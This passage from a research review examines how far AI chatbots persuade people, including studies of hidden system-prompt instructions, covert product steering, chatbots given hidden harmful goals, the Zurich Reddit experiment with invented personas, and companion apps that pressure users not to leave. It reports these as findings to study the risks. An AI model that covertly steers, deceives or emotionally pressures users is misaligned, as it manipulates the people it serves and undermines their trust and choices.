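*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 ways of writing replies to toxic comments on Reddit. The best ones gave the model the preceding messages and some of the commenter's earlier posts, and raters found these replies more suitable and persuasive than generic ones. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. The study used Llama 2, a model from 2023. It measured how persuasive the replies seemed to recruited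 raters, so it does not show whether they would change the commenters' behaviour. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment on behaviour by Bär and colleagues, in which replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

### Answering a person's own reasons

A chatbot can tailor an argument to the reasons a person gives, as well as to cruder information such as age and party. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. According to Caffier and colleagues' summary of the results, belief fell by about 20 percent among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months.

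Knowing why someone holds a belief helps a chatbot choose relevant facts, so this kind of tailoring is compatible with factual argument. For example, someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave needs a different answer from someone who thinks radiation would have killed the astronauts.

However, the experiment does not show how much the tailoring contributed, because, as Yazan and colleagues point out, every conversation meant to change a belief was personalised. As a caution, they cite three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in an analysis done afterwards. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and found no significant difference.

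The "unpersonalised" chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested started with no information about the person, but they could still read and respond to each reply. Their 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having information in advance, not of adapting during the conversation. If the woman with the sleep trouble tells the assistant about her mother, it can use that even without a profile of her.

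Conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than a fixed message, and this difference comes closer to measuring the effect of adaptation. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and the fixed message was 200 words long, so people in conversations also had time to read many more facts. A fairer comparison would give a second group a fixed text as long and as full of facts as the conversations.

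### Why the results disagree

The table lists the studies that compared tailored and untailored messages of the same kind and reported the difference.

| Study | People | Tailored to | Format | Tailored compared with untailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic facts | Debate | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues, final sub-study | 297 | One personality trait | Single ad | $117 more for a trip; no significant difference for sneakers |
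| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One to nine demographic or political facts | Single message | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics | Conversation | 0.43 points higher |
| Caffier and colleagues | 658 and 642 | Four demographic facts | Social media post | No gain, then 2.6% more of a ten-cent bonus |
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral tone | 407 | Work, studies and hobbies | Conversation | About 7 points lower |

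The quality of the untailored message explains much of the difference between the studies' results. Matz and colleagues got their generic ads by asking for "a short ad for a Nike Sneaker", with no instruction to make it persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style to persuade as strongly as possible, which left tailoring much less room to improve the message. The experiments by Lin and colleagues also suggest that the comparison matters, because the apparent benefit of tailoring was no longer significant once there was a proper control group.

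*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) shows that AI ads can appeal strongly to people without being tailored to them. When ads were matched to people's personalities, people chose the AI ads about as often as the human-made ones, 51.1 to 48.9 percent. When the ads instead used general principles of persuasion, such as authority and consensus, people preferred the AI ads by 59.1 to 40.9 percent. But both experiments compared AI ads with human-made ones, and the second also included images, so they do not directly show that general appeals beat tailored ones.

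Researchers disagree about which personal information is most useful for tailoring. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who co-wrote the 2024 study, argue that demographic facts are too crude and that personality and values would work better. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) gives Teeny's example of a science-fiction fan who sees ads for fantasy films but can't stand dragons and elves. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain this information. They agreed that GPT-4 may not have tailored its messages enough. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely to think the message would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves.

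Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring has shown small effects because the personal information used was too crude. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found an advantage for political ads matched to personality. But Salvi and colleagues used only demographics and found one of the larger effects, while Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own explanations of their views and found a small one. People tend to reveal their reasons during a conversation, so giving them to the model in advance may add little. They might help more in a single message, where the writer has no other way to learn them.

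**Messages and conversations.** Hackenburg and Margetts expected that tailoring might help more in a dialogue than in a single message. Later experiments give this little support, since tailoring had an effect of less than half a point in data from nearly 77,000 people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a clear advantage for conversation in much larger samples, but that doesn't show that using a person's profile makes a conversation more persuasive.

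The effect of tailoring may depend on the topic, because the differences between people that it relies on may be larger for holidays than for sanctions on China. One person may visit Rome for the nightlife and another for the museums, but Matz and colleagues found no significant gain from tailoring messages about sneakers. Hackenburg and Margetts tested four political issues and found that tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones on China and NATO, and no differently on digital privacy and renewable energy. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data no longer significantly outperformed humans on topics where people held strong opinions. This explanation is plausible, but the studies that found differences between topics covered too few products and issues to establish which ones suit tailoring.

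Tailoring tends to look more effective when researchers ask people to rate a message than when they measure changes in opinion or behaviour, because people can find a message persuasive without being persuaded by it. In one sub-study by Matz and colleagues, each participant saw a single ad and a single political speech. Those whose personality or politics matched the text rated it as more effective, but they were not willing to pay or donate significantly more. Wei and colleagues cite two experiments on charity conversations in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

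The literature will exaggerate an effect if researchers publish small studies mainly when they find one, a problem called publication bias. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (*g* = 0.02, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). One test found signs that small studies reported unusual results (*P* = 0.018), but a second method estimated that no studies were missing.

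The 12 estimates provide almost no evidence about tailoring, because only one, from Salvi and colleagues, involved a personalised chatbot. In the table, the largest advantages for tailoring come from two of the smaller studies, which is what publication bias would produce. But those studies also differ from the larger ones in topic, outcome and baseline, and the small study by Yazan and colleagues found the opposite. There are too few comparable trials to tell whether publication bias explains the pattern.

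Differences in baseline and measure explain much of the disagreement between studies. The results also conflict less than they appear to, because the range that Salvi and colleagues report includes both a large benefit and none. In political conversations, giving a model facts about a person probably makes it slightly more persuasive. There is less evidence on buying decisions, where the benefit could be larger. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make better use of a profile.

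### Learning from one person's reactions

Nearly all these studies gave the chatbot participants' traits or opinions from a questionnaire. A system built on Rosenberg's feedback loop would instead learn from the woman's own reactions. Traits could be a poor substitute for these reactions, since personality explained little of the variation in the 2012 experiments on influence strategies.

Several studies come close to testing whether a conversational AI can learn from a person's own reactions how to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a personalised scoring model on real changes of opinion, but these came from other people with known profiles. Cima and colleagues gave their model a person's earlier posts, but not that person's reactions to earlier attempts at persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues followed the same people for five days in their memory trial, but their chatbot was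 not trying to persuade anyone of a set position. Kaptein and van Halteren's reminder system did learn from each person's reactions, but it could only choose among four kinds of email.

None of these trials had a chatbot pursue a set goal with the same person over several conversations, use what had worked on that person before, and compete against an identical chatbot without that record. The small effect of supplied traits cannot stand in for the result. A record of reactions might be much more useful, or it might be too short and noisy to help, as the arithmetic on how many tries it takes suggests. Most of the experiments on tailoring also ended after one sitting. (The next section covers a field experiment that ran for eight weeks.)

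## Do the effects hold in everyday use?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Outside a study, the woman with the sleep trouble might use her assistant for recipes and work emails for a month before she mentions sleep. Until then, the assistant would have no occasion to follow a sponsor's instruction to recommend supplements. These experiments therefore measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a subject comes up, but not how often it comes up.

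### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another chatbot could bring along a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks the assistant was unbiased on the trial's main topic, and participants did everyday tasks with it, such as planning a trip. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

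- **Hidden arguments (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, a confidential line in the system prompt told the assistant to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- **One open conversation (632 people):** the assistant had no such instruction, but in the final survey another chatbot argued against the person's view at length.
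- **Control (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instruction, and the chat in the final survey was about autumn.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to raise the topic at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any subject.

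| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Plausible range | 0 to 0.069 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, as if in a referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
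| Users' sense that it was biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

The hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, and their effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The weekly surveys showed no sign that this effect grew over time.

### Why the effect was so small

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end of the study. They estimate that reaching the same share without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

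Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who encountered an argument for the assigned side because of the instruction. They divided the average effect by the share of people in this group, 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD. The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who did not encounter such an argument.

So scarce opportunities explain only part of the gap. If everyone had encountered the argument, the average effect would have doubled to 0.068 SD, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest is because each mention had little effect. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would offer the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected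 to offer the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

Timing probably matters too. The survey measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a hidden argument could be weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers looked at this group only afterwards, and its members were not randomly selected. They cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so the trial does not show how long the open conversation's large effect lasted.

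A hidden instruction can work better when people are already discussing the subject. In a pilot in July, the researchers instructed the assistant either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account, then paid people to discuss social media with it. The one-sided assistant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect on basic income, although users had no more warning of its aim. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine weeks.

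### The cost of being noticed

A company could reach more people by having its chatbot raise a subject more often, but users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it.

Even the restrained instruction about basic income made people 0.11 SD less willing than the control group to recommend the assistant or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this could drive customers away, but the evidence for that is thin. The group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But because everyone was paid to use it, their steady use doesn't show that they would have stayed without pay.

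### What the trial leaves untested

The trial is a good test of whether a company could quietly shift its users' politics by adding a line to the system prompt, but it did not test Rosenberg's feedback loop. The assistant had information about which side each person was on, and sometimes a summary of that person's preferences, but it did not learn which appeals worked on whom. Its instruction stayed the same for all eight weeks. The two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had no extra training in persuasion, though such training has made other models more persuasive.

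The trial also covered a single policy. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views, and they chose their topic partly because conversations offered so many chances to raise it. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on their platform, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. They emailed nearly 5 million voters to enrol 4,423, and participants were more politically engaged than voters in general and more often Democrats. Participants also knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive information.

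### When the user raises the subject

Customers come to a shopping assistant with a question, so it does not have to wait for a chance to influence them. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people talk to an assistant based on GPT-4 and then make a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers instructed the assistant to ask about people's preferences and subtly steer them towards one of the products without lying, and they varied which product it favoured.

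About 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. That figure compares steering toward one product with steering toward the other, so steering in a single direction has a smaller effect, changing the choices of about 18 people in 100 if both directions work equally well. The effect was somewhat stronger among the roughly 39 percent of participants who did not notice any steering, but it was also significant among those who did.

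The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is a larger and more realistic successor by a different team. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to promote the sponsored books and hide the promotion. With this version, 40.7 percent of people picked a sponsored book, compared with 26.8 percent when the chatbot described all books neutrally. Only 14.6 percent of those who talked to the promotional version reported any bias.

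Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. They kept it at similar rates whether or not a chatbot had pushed them towards it, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But in every group, more than 60 percent took the dollar. Most people evidently did not care much which book they had chosen, and such a choice is probably easier to steer than one that costs real money.

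In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied hypothetical choices with more at stake. They gave 233 Chinese- or English-speaking adults three scenarios each, about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription.

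Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| Change in preferred option | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
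|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both areas, and adding the list of tactics did not raise them further, so a sponsor may not need expertise in manipulation. Most people who talked to the two manipulative chatbots called them helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13 percent of those who used the second chatbot and 29 percent of those who used the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

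All three chatbots received the participant's personality traits, so the experiment doesn't show whether tailoring contributed. The researchers also wrote the user's question for each scenario, and the products had no brands to look up. A person with a real budget and weight problem might ask a doctor or read reviews. Even the helpful chatbot's users switched to a harmful purchase in 28 percent of cases, so some of these preferences were easy to change.

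In the e-book experiment, a concealed instruction influenced about 14 people in 100, while the hidden arguments about basic income influenced about one in 100. The e-book participants were all there to choose a book, few had a settled preference, and the chatbot described all the alternatives. But they were shopping because the researchers had asked them to. None of these three studies observed people who turned to an assistant with their own questions and their own money, so none is a commercial equivalent of the eight-week trial.

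### From opinions to actions

Velez and colleagues measured opinions, but a chatbot might change what people do without changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, later published in *PNAS*) reports two experiments on this with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and submitted the form. The control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political, such as recycling.

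The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by an average of 8 pence.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing a model to use facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among the other seven, which included getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, too few to rule out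 a moderate correlation.

Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A hidden campaign like the one on basic income, which argued against each person's view, would miss these existing supporters. Prompting supporters to act could matter more in an election than converting opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort than voting. Participants were also paid for these conversations, and the researchers caution that it may be hard to get people to have them without pay.

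### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Over about four months, they posted 1,783 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a forum where users award a delta to arguments that change their minds. Some comments were generic, some imitated the forum's style, and some drew on the user's age, gender and politics, which an AI had inferred from the user's earlier posts.

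The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives success rates of 18 percent for personalised AI comments, 17 percent for generic ones and about 3 percent for human commenters. The AI comments received 137 deltas, or 7.7 percent of the number posted, so the 17 and 18 percent rates must come from a smaller set of cases. The one-point advantage for personalisation is consistent with the small effects of tailoring in the survey experiments.

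The comparison with humans is less informative because the accounts used invented personal histories. One posted as a male survivor of sexual assault, another as a former surrogate mother, and others as doctors or lawyers. Nobody can tell how much of their success came from the arguments and how much from the false testimony. People also go to ChangeMyView to ask for counterarguments, so the accounts had opportunities to persuade that are scarce in everyday use.

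The researchers did not get consent from users or permission from the moderators, whom they told only after collecting the data. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they defended the deception as necessary for research of high social importance and said they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans on the forum.

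The university's ethics commission issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal and did not ask the team to withhold the results. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the university said the committee's decisions are not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, so their draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), is the team's only account of the results. It suggests that covert AI comments can change people's minds on a debating forum, but without a full paper it is weak evidence of how often they do.

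### Reach and strength

The average effect of a persuasive chatbot on a population is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on those people. For the hidden arguments about basic income, that is 0.51 × 0.068, or about 0.034 SD. An open conversation with an effect of 0.36 SD would have the same average effect if it reached 9 percent of users.

Chatbots have few opportunities for political persuasion in everyday use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. If these rates held for eight weeks, each user had 65 conversations in that time (the average in the group with hidden arguments), and the election conversations were spread randomly across users, 28 percent of users would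 discuss elections or voting at least once and 0.65 percent would ask for a voting recommendation.

Suppose also that a single conversation moves votes by 21 percentage points, as the open one did for basic income:

- **Persuading everyone who mentions the election:** 0.28 × 21 = 5.9 percentage points
- **Persuading only those who ask how to vote:** 0.0065 × 21 = 0.14 percentage points

The first figure is almost certainly too high, because political conversations cluster among the same people. If conversations in the trial had been spread evenly, 89 percent of the group would have encountered the topic of basic income, but only 60 percent did. People who talk about politics also tend to have firm views, and users would notice open campaigning.

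The same calculation gives a different result for shopping. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 23 percent of US consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. If a concealed instruction moved 14 in 100 of them, about 3 in 100 consumers would have bought a sponsored product that month instead of something else. This too is an upper estimate, because it assumes that every assistant had such an instruction and that real purchases are as easy to steer as the choice of a free e-book. Still, commercial steering may need less persuasive skill than political steering to have a noticeable effect.

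Sceptics focus mainly on reach. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change minds but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He considers it harder to get people's attention, and harder still to shift an opinion they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The conversation costs almost nothing, so most of the expense presumably comes from getting people to have it.

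The eight-week trial, published after Simon's article, largely supports his argument about politics. His argument is weaker where people already bring their questions to an assistant, because the operator has their attention. People may also ask more such questions as they use chatbots in more parts of their lives.

A small average effect can also occur alongside large effects on a few people. Suppose that 2 percent of users are highly susceptible, which would be 23 of the 1,154 people in the hidden-arguments group who completed the final survey. If each of them moved by a full standard deviation (SD) and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.02 SD. The trial could not reliably distinguish an effect that small from chance, because its standard error was 0.018 SD.

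Velez and colleagues looked for groups that responded more strongly. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the assistant from the start and 0.021 among those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their instruction also made no distinction between users, whereas the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to single out a susceptible 2 percent. No one has shown that real users include such a group, or that a chatbot could find it. Reliably detecting an average effect of 0.02 SD would take roughly six times as many people as completed this trial, and the average would not show whether a few people had moved a lot or everyone had moved a little.

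## What are companies already doing?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the chatbot its sales goal. Operators now have commercial reasons to set one themselves, because several earn money from advertising in or around their assistants. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, which is still small for its reach, at less than a dollar per weekly user.

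### Who sells ads, and what they use from chats

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects the companies' official statements up to May 2026. The table combines these with later announcements.

| Company | Ads in its assistants | What it uses from conversations to choose ads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers, on the Free and Go plans | The current chat and, with personalisation on, past chats, memory and reactions to earlier ads |
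| Google | Ads above, below and in some markets within AI Overviews, the summaries on its search page; also ads in AI Mode, its conversational search | For AI Overviews, the signals in its existing ad auctions |
| Microsoft | Ads below Copilot's answers, each with a line linking it to the conversation | The whole conversation in that session |
| Meta | No disclosed paid placement in Meta AI's answers | Chats with Meta AI, to choose ads and posts on Facebook, Instagram and other Meta products |
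| Anthropic | None in Claude, and a promise to keep it that way | Not applicable |

Google's position on ads in its Gemini app has shifted within a year. In January, Google said it had no current plans for them (Fortune, 2026). In December, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) described a job listing for an engineering director who would build them. The listing mentions using context from several messages to match people with ads.

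Less official documentation is available for Amazon and xAI. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) lists both among seven out of nine companies that are "confirmed or likely" to use AI chat for advertising, along with Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Snap. The report was written for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American group that campaigns for privacy and children's rights online. Its count includes both ads inside a chat and the use of chats to target ads elsewhere. A month earlier, Qiu and Mei had found no official description of an advertising product in xAI's Grok, so the evidence for including xAI may be weaker. Amazon's advertisers can also buy space in ChatGPT, under a deal described in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026).

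How often people see these ads depends on what they ask. SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm, tested more than 50,000 commercial prompts in ChatGPT and found ads on about 26 percent of them, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. Some ads appeared next to unrelated topics. The firm's earlier figure for Google's AI Mode was 29 percent.

Academic researchers created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than 3 per 100. Accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, whatever their ethnic group. This suggests that the system responds to differences between users, but not that the ads were more persuasive to poorer people.

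### From a conversation to an ad

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT chooses an ad:

1. **Search.** The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find possible ads.
2. **Nominate.** A language model interprets the chat and proposes candidates.
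3. **Filter.** Separate checks cover relevance, likely engagement, the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's rules.
4. **Auction.** An auction program, rather than the language model, picks the winner and sets the price.
5. **Display.** Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

Qiu and Mei describe the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. In a standard auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. If one mattress maker bids $3 a click with a score of 0.5 and another bids $2 with a score of 0.9, the second wins by 1.8 to 1.5. It pays just enough to match its rival, which is 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or about $1.67 a click. The details a person gives in a chat can therefore help a more relevant ad beat a higher bid.

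OpenAI also learns what people buy after seeing an ad. Its privacy policy now lets advertisers send it purchase data, PPC Land reports, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists services that make this easier. Together with data on clicks, this can help OpenAI choose ads better, much as similar data does on Facebook.

OpenAI is exploring regional experiments with outside measurement firms to find out how many purchases the ads cause. In these experiments, an advertiser runs ads in some areas, withholds them in others and compares sales. The result is an average effect for a region, so it doesn't show how persuadable any one person is.

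### What users can refuse

ChatGPT users can turn off personalised ads. The system then chooses ads using the current chat and a few other details; Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* mentions general location and device type. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can also keep personalisation on but exclude past chats and memory. People on the Free plan can remove ads in exchange for fewer messages and features. Those on Go, the cheapest paid plan, can't do this without moving to Free or to a more expensive plan. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

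Deleting a memory takes some care because, according to OpenAI's instructions for the memory feature, choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the original source, and deleting the memory summary does not delete past chats.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose their ads and recommendations, and they can opt out only by not using the assistant (Fortune, 2025). The change did not apply in the EU or the UK at launch (MacRumors, 2025).

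Meta and OpenAI both make exceptions for sensitive subjects. Meta says it does not use conversations about health, religion, politics and certain other topics to target ads, according to the announcement quoted by 9to5Mac (2025). OpenAI promises not to place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, but its help page contains no promise that a health conversation will never influence an ad in a later chat about something else.

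If the woman with the sleep trouble used ChatGPT, OpenAI's rule should keep a supplement ad away from the exchange about her mother. If she asked for a new mattress the next day, the system would have to determine whether the conversation was still about her health.

### Placing an ad and altering an answer

A labelled ad for a supplement below an answer about sleep leaves the answer unchanged. An operator could instead have the assistant recommend the supplement in the answer, or describe competing products less favourably. Qiu and Mei found that the major systems with documented ads keep a visible boundary between ads and answers. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads will not influence answers. The boundary is slightly less clear in ChatGPT and Copilot, where a model writes text to introduce the ad.

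Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four tiers, each harder to observe than the one before. In the sleep case they might look like this:

- **Product advertising:** the assistant names the sponsor's supplement.
- **Content framing:** it names no brand but presents supplements as the natural answer to bad sleep.
- **Behavioural redirection:** it sends her to a shop rather than to a doctor.
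- **Long-term preference shaping:** over months, she comes to feel that she needs a product to sleep.

Their measure of influence, like the formula for persuadability, compares what happens with and without an intervention:

ATE(*π*) = P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

Here *x* is the product, *u* the user's preferences and *c* the conversation. The term do(*π*) means that the operator intervenes, for example by adding an instruction to the system prompt, and do(∅) means that it does not. If the assistant recommends the supplement in 30 of 100 conversations with the instruction and in 10 of 100 without it, the instruction's effect is 20 percentage points.

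The definition covers a product being "recommended or selected", which are separate outcomes because a chatbot can recommend something that nobody buys. The definition also shows why a user can hardly detect framing, since she sees only one answer and not the one she would have received without the sponsor. The operator could run both versions, as Salvi and colleagues did with their e-book shoppers.

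Payment is only one possible cause of a biased answer. Qiu and Mei add that a platform can favor its own products, and that outsiders can write web pages or product descriptions that lead a model to recommend their products. An operator's answers can therefore serve a seller even if the operator keeps its advertisers from influencing them.

Experiments suggest why companies might be tempted to remove the boundary between ads and answers. Qiu and Mei summarise research in which people often failed to notice ads embedded in answers and sometimes found those answers at least as helpful as ones without ads. Removing the boundary also carries a commercial risk. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants who learned about the embedded ads considered them manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the answers less.

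Since Qiu and Mei's survey, OpenAI has begun testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. After clicking an ad, a user can start a labelled chat with an agent sponsored by the business. According to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, the user can explain what matters to them and ask follow-up questions, and the chat is separate from the original one.

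This is close to what Rosenberg called targeted conversational influence, because the agent works for a sponsor and can respond to the user's reasons. The main difference from the sleep case is that the user knows who the sponsor is and has chosen to talk to the agent. The tests involve selected advertisers in the United States.

### Companion apps that make it hard to leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and can earn more from subscriptions, purchases or ads if people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 short conversations in which a language model played the user and then tried to leave.

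Five of the apps answered an average of 37 percent of farewells with emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that the companion would suffer. Others hinted at something the user would miss, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, never did this, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

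The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. The multiple is large partly because people write very little after a neutral farewell. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app.

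The audit documents what the apps wrote, but not why. A company may have asked for clinging replies, or a model may have learned them from romantic fiction or from training that rewards long conversations. The apps also didn't need to know anything about a particular user, because the goodbye was enough to trigger the reply.

### The limits companies set themselves

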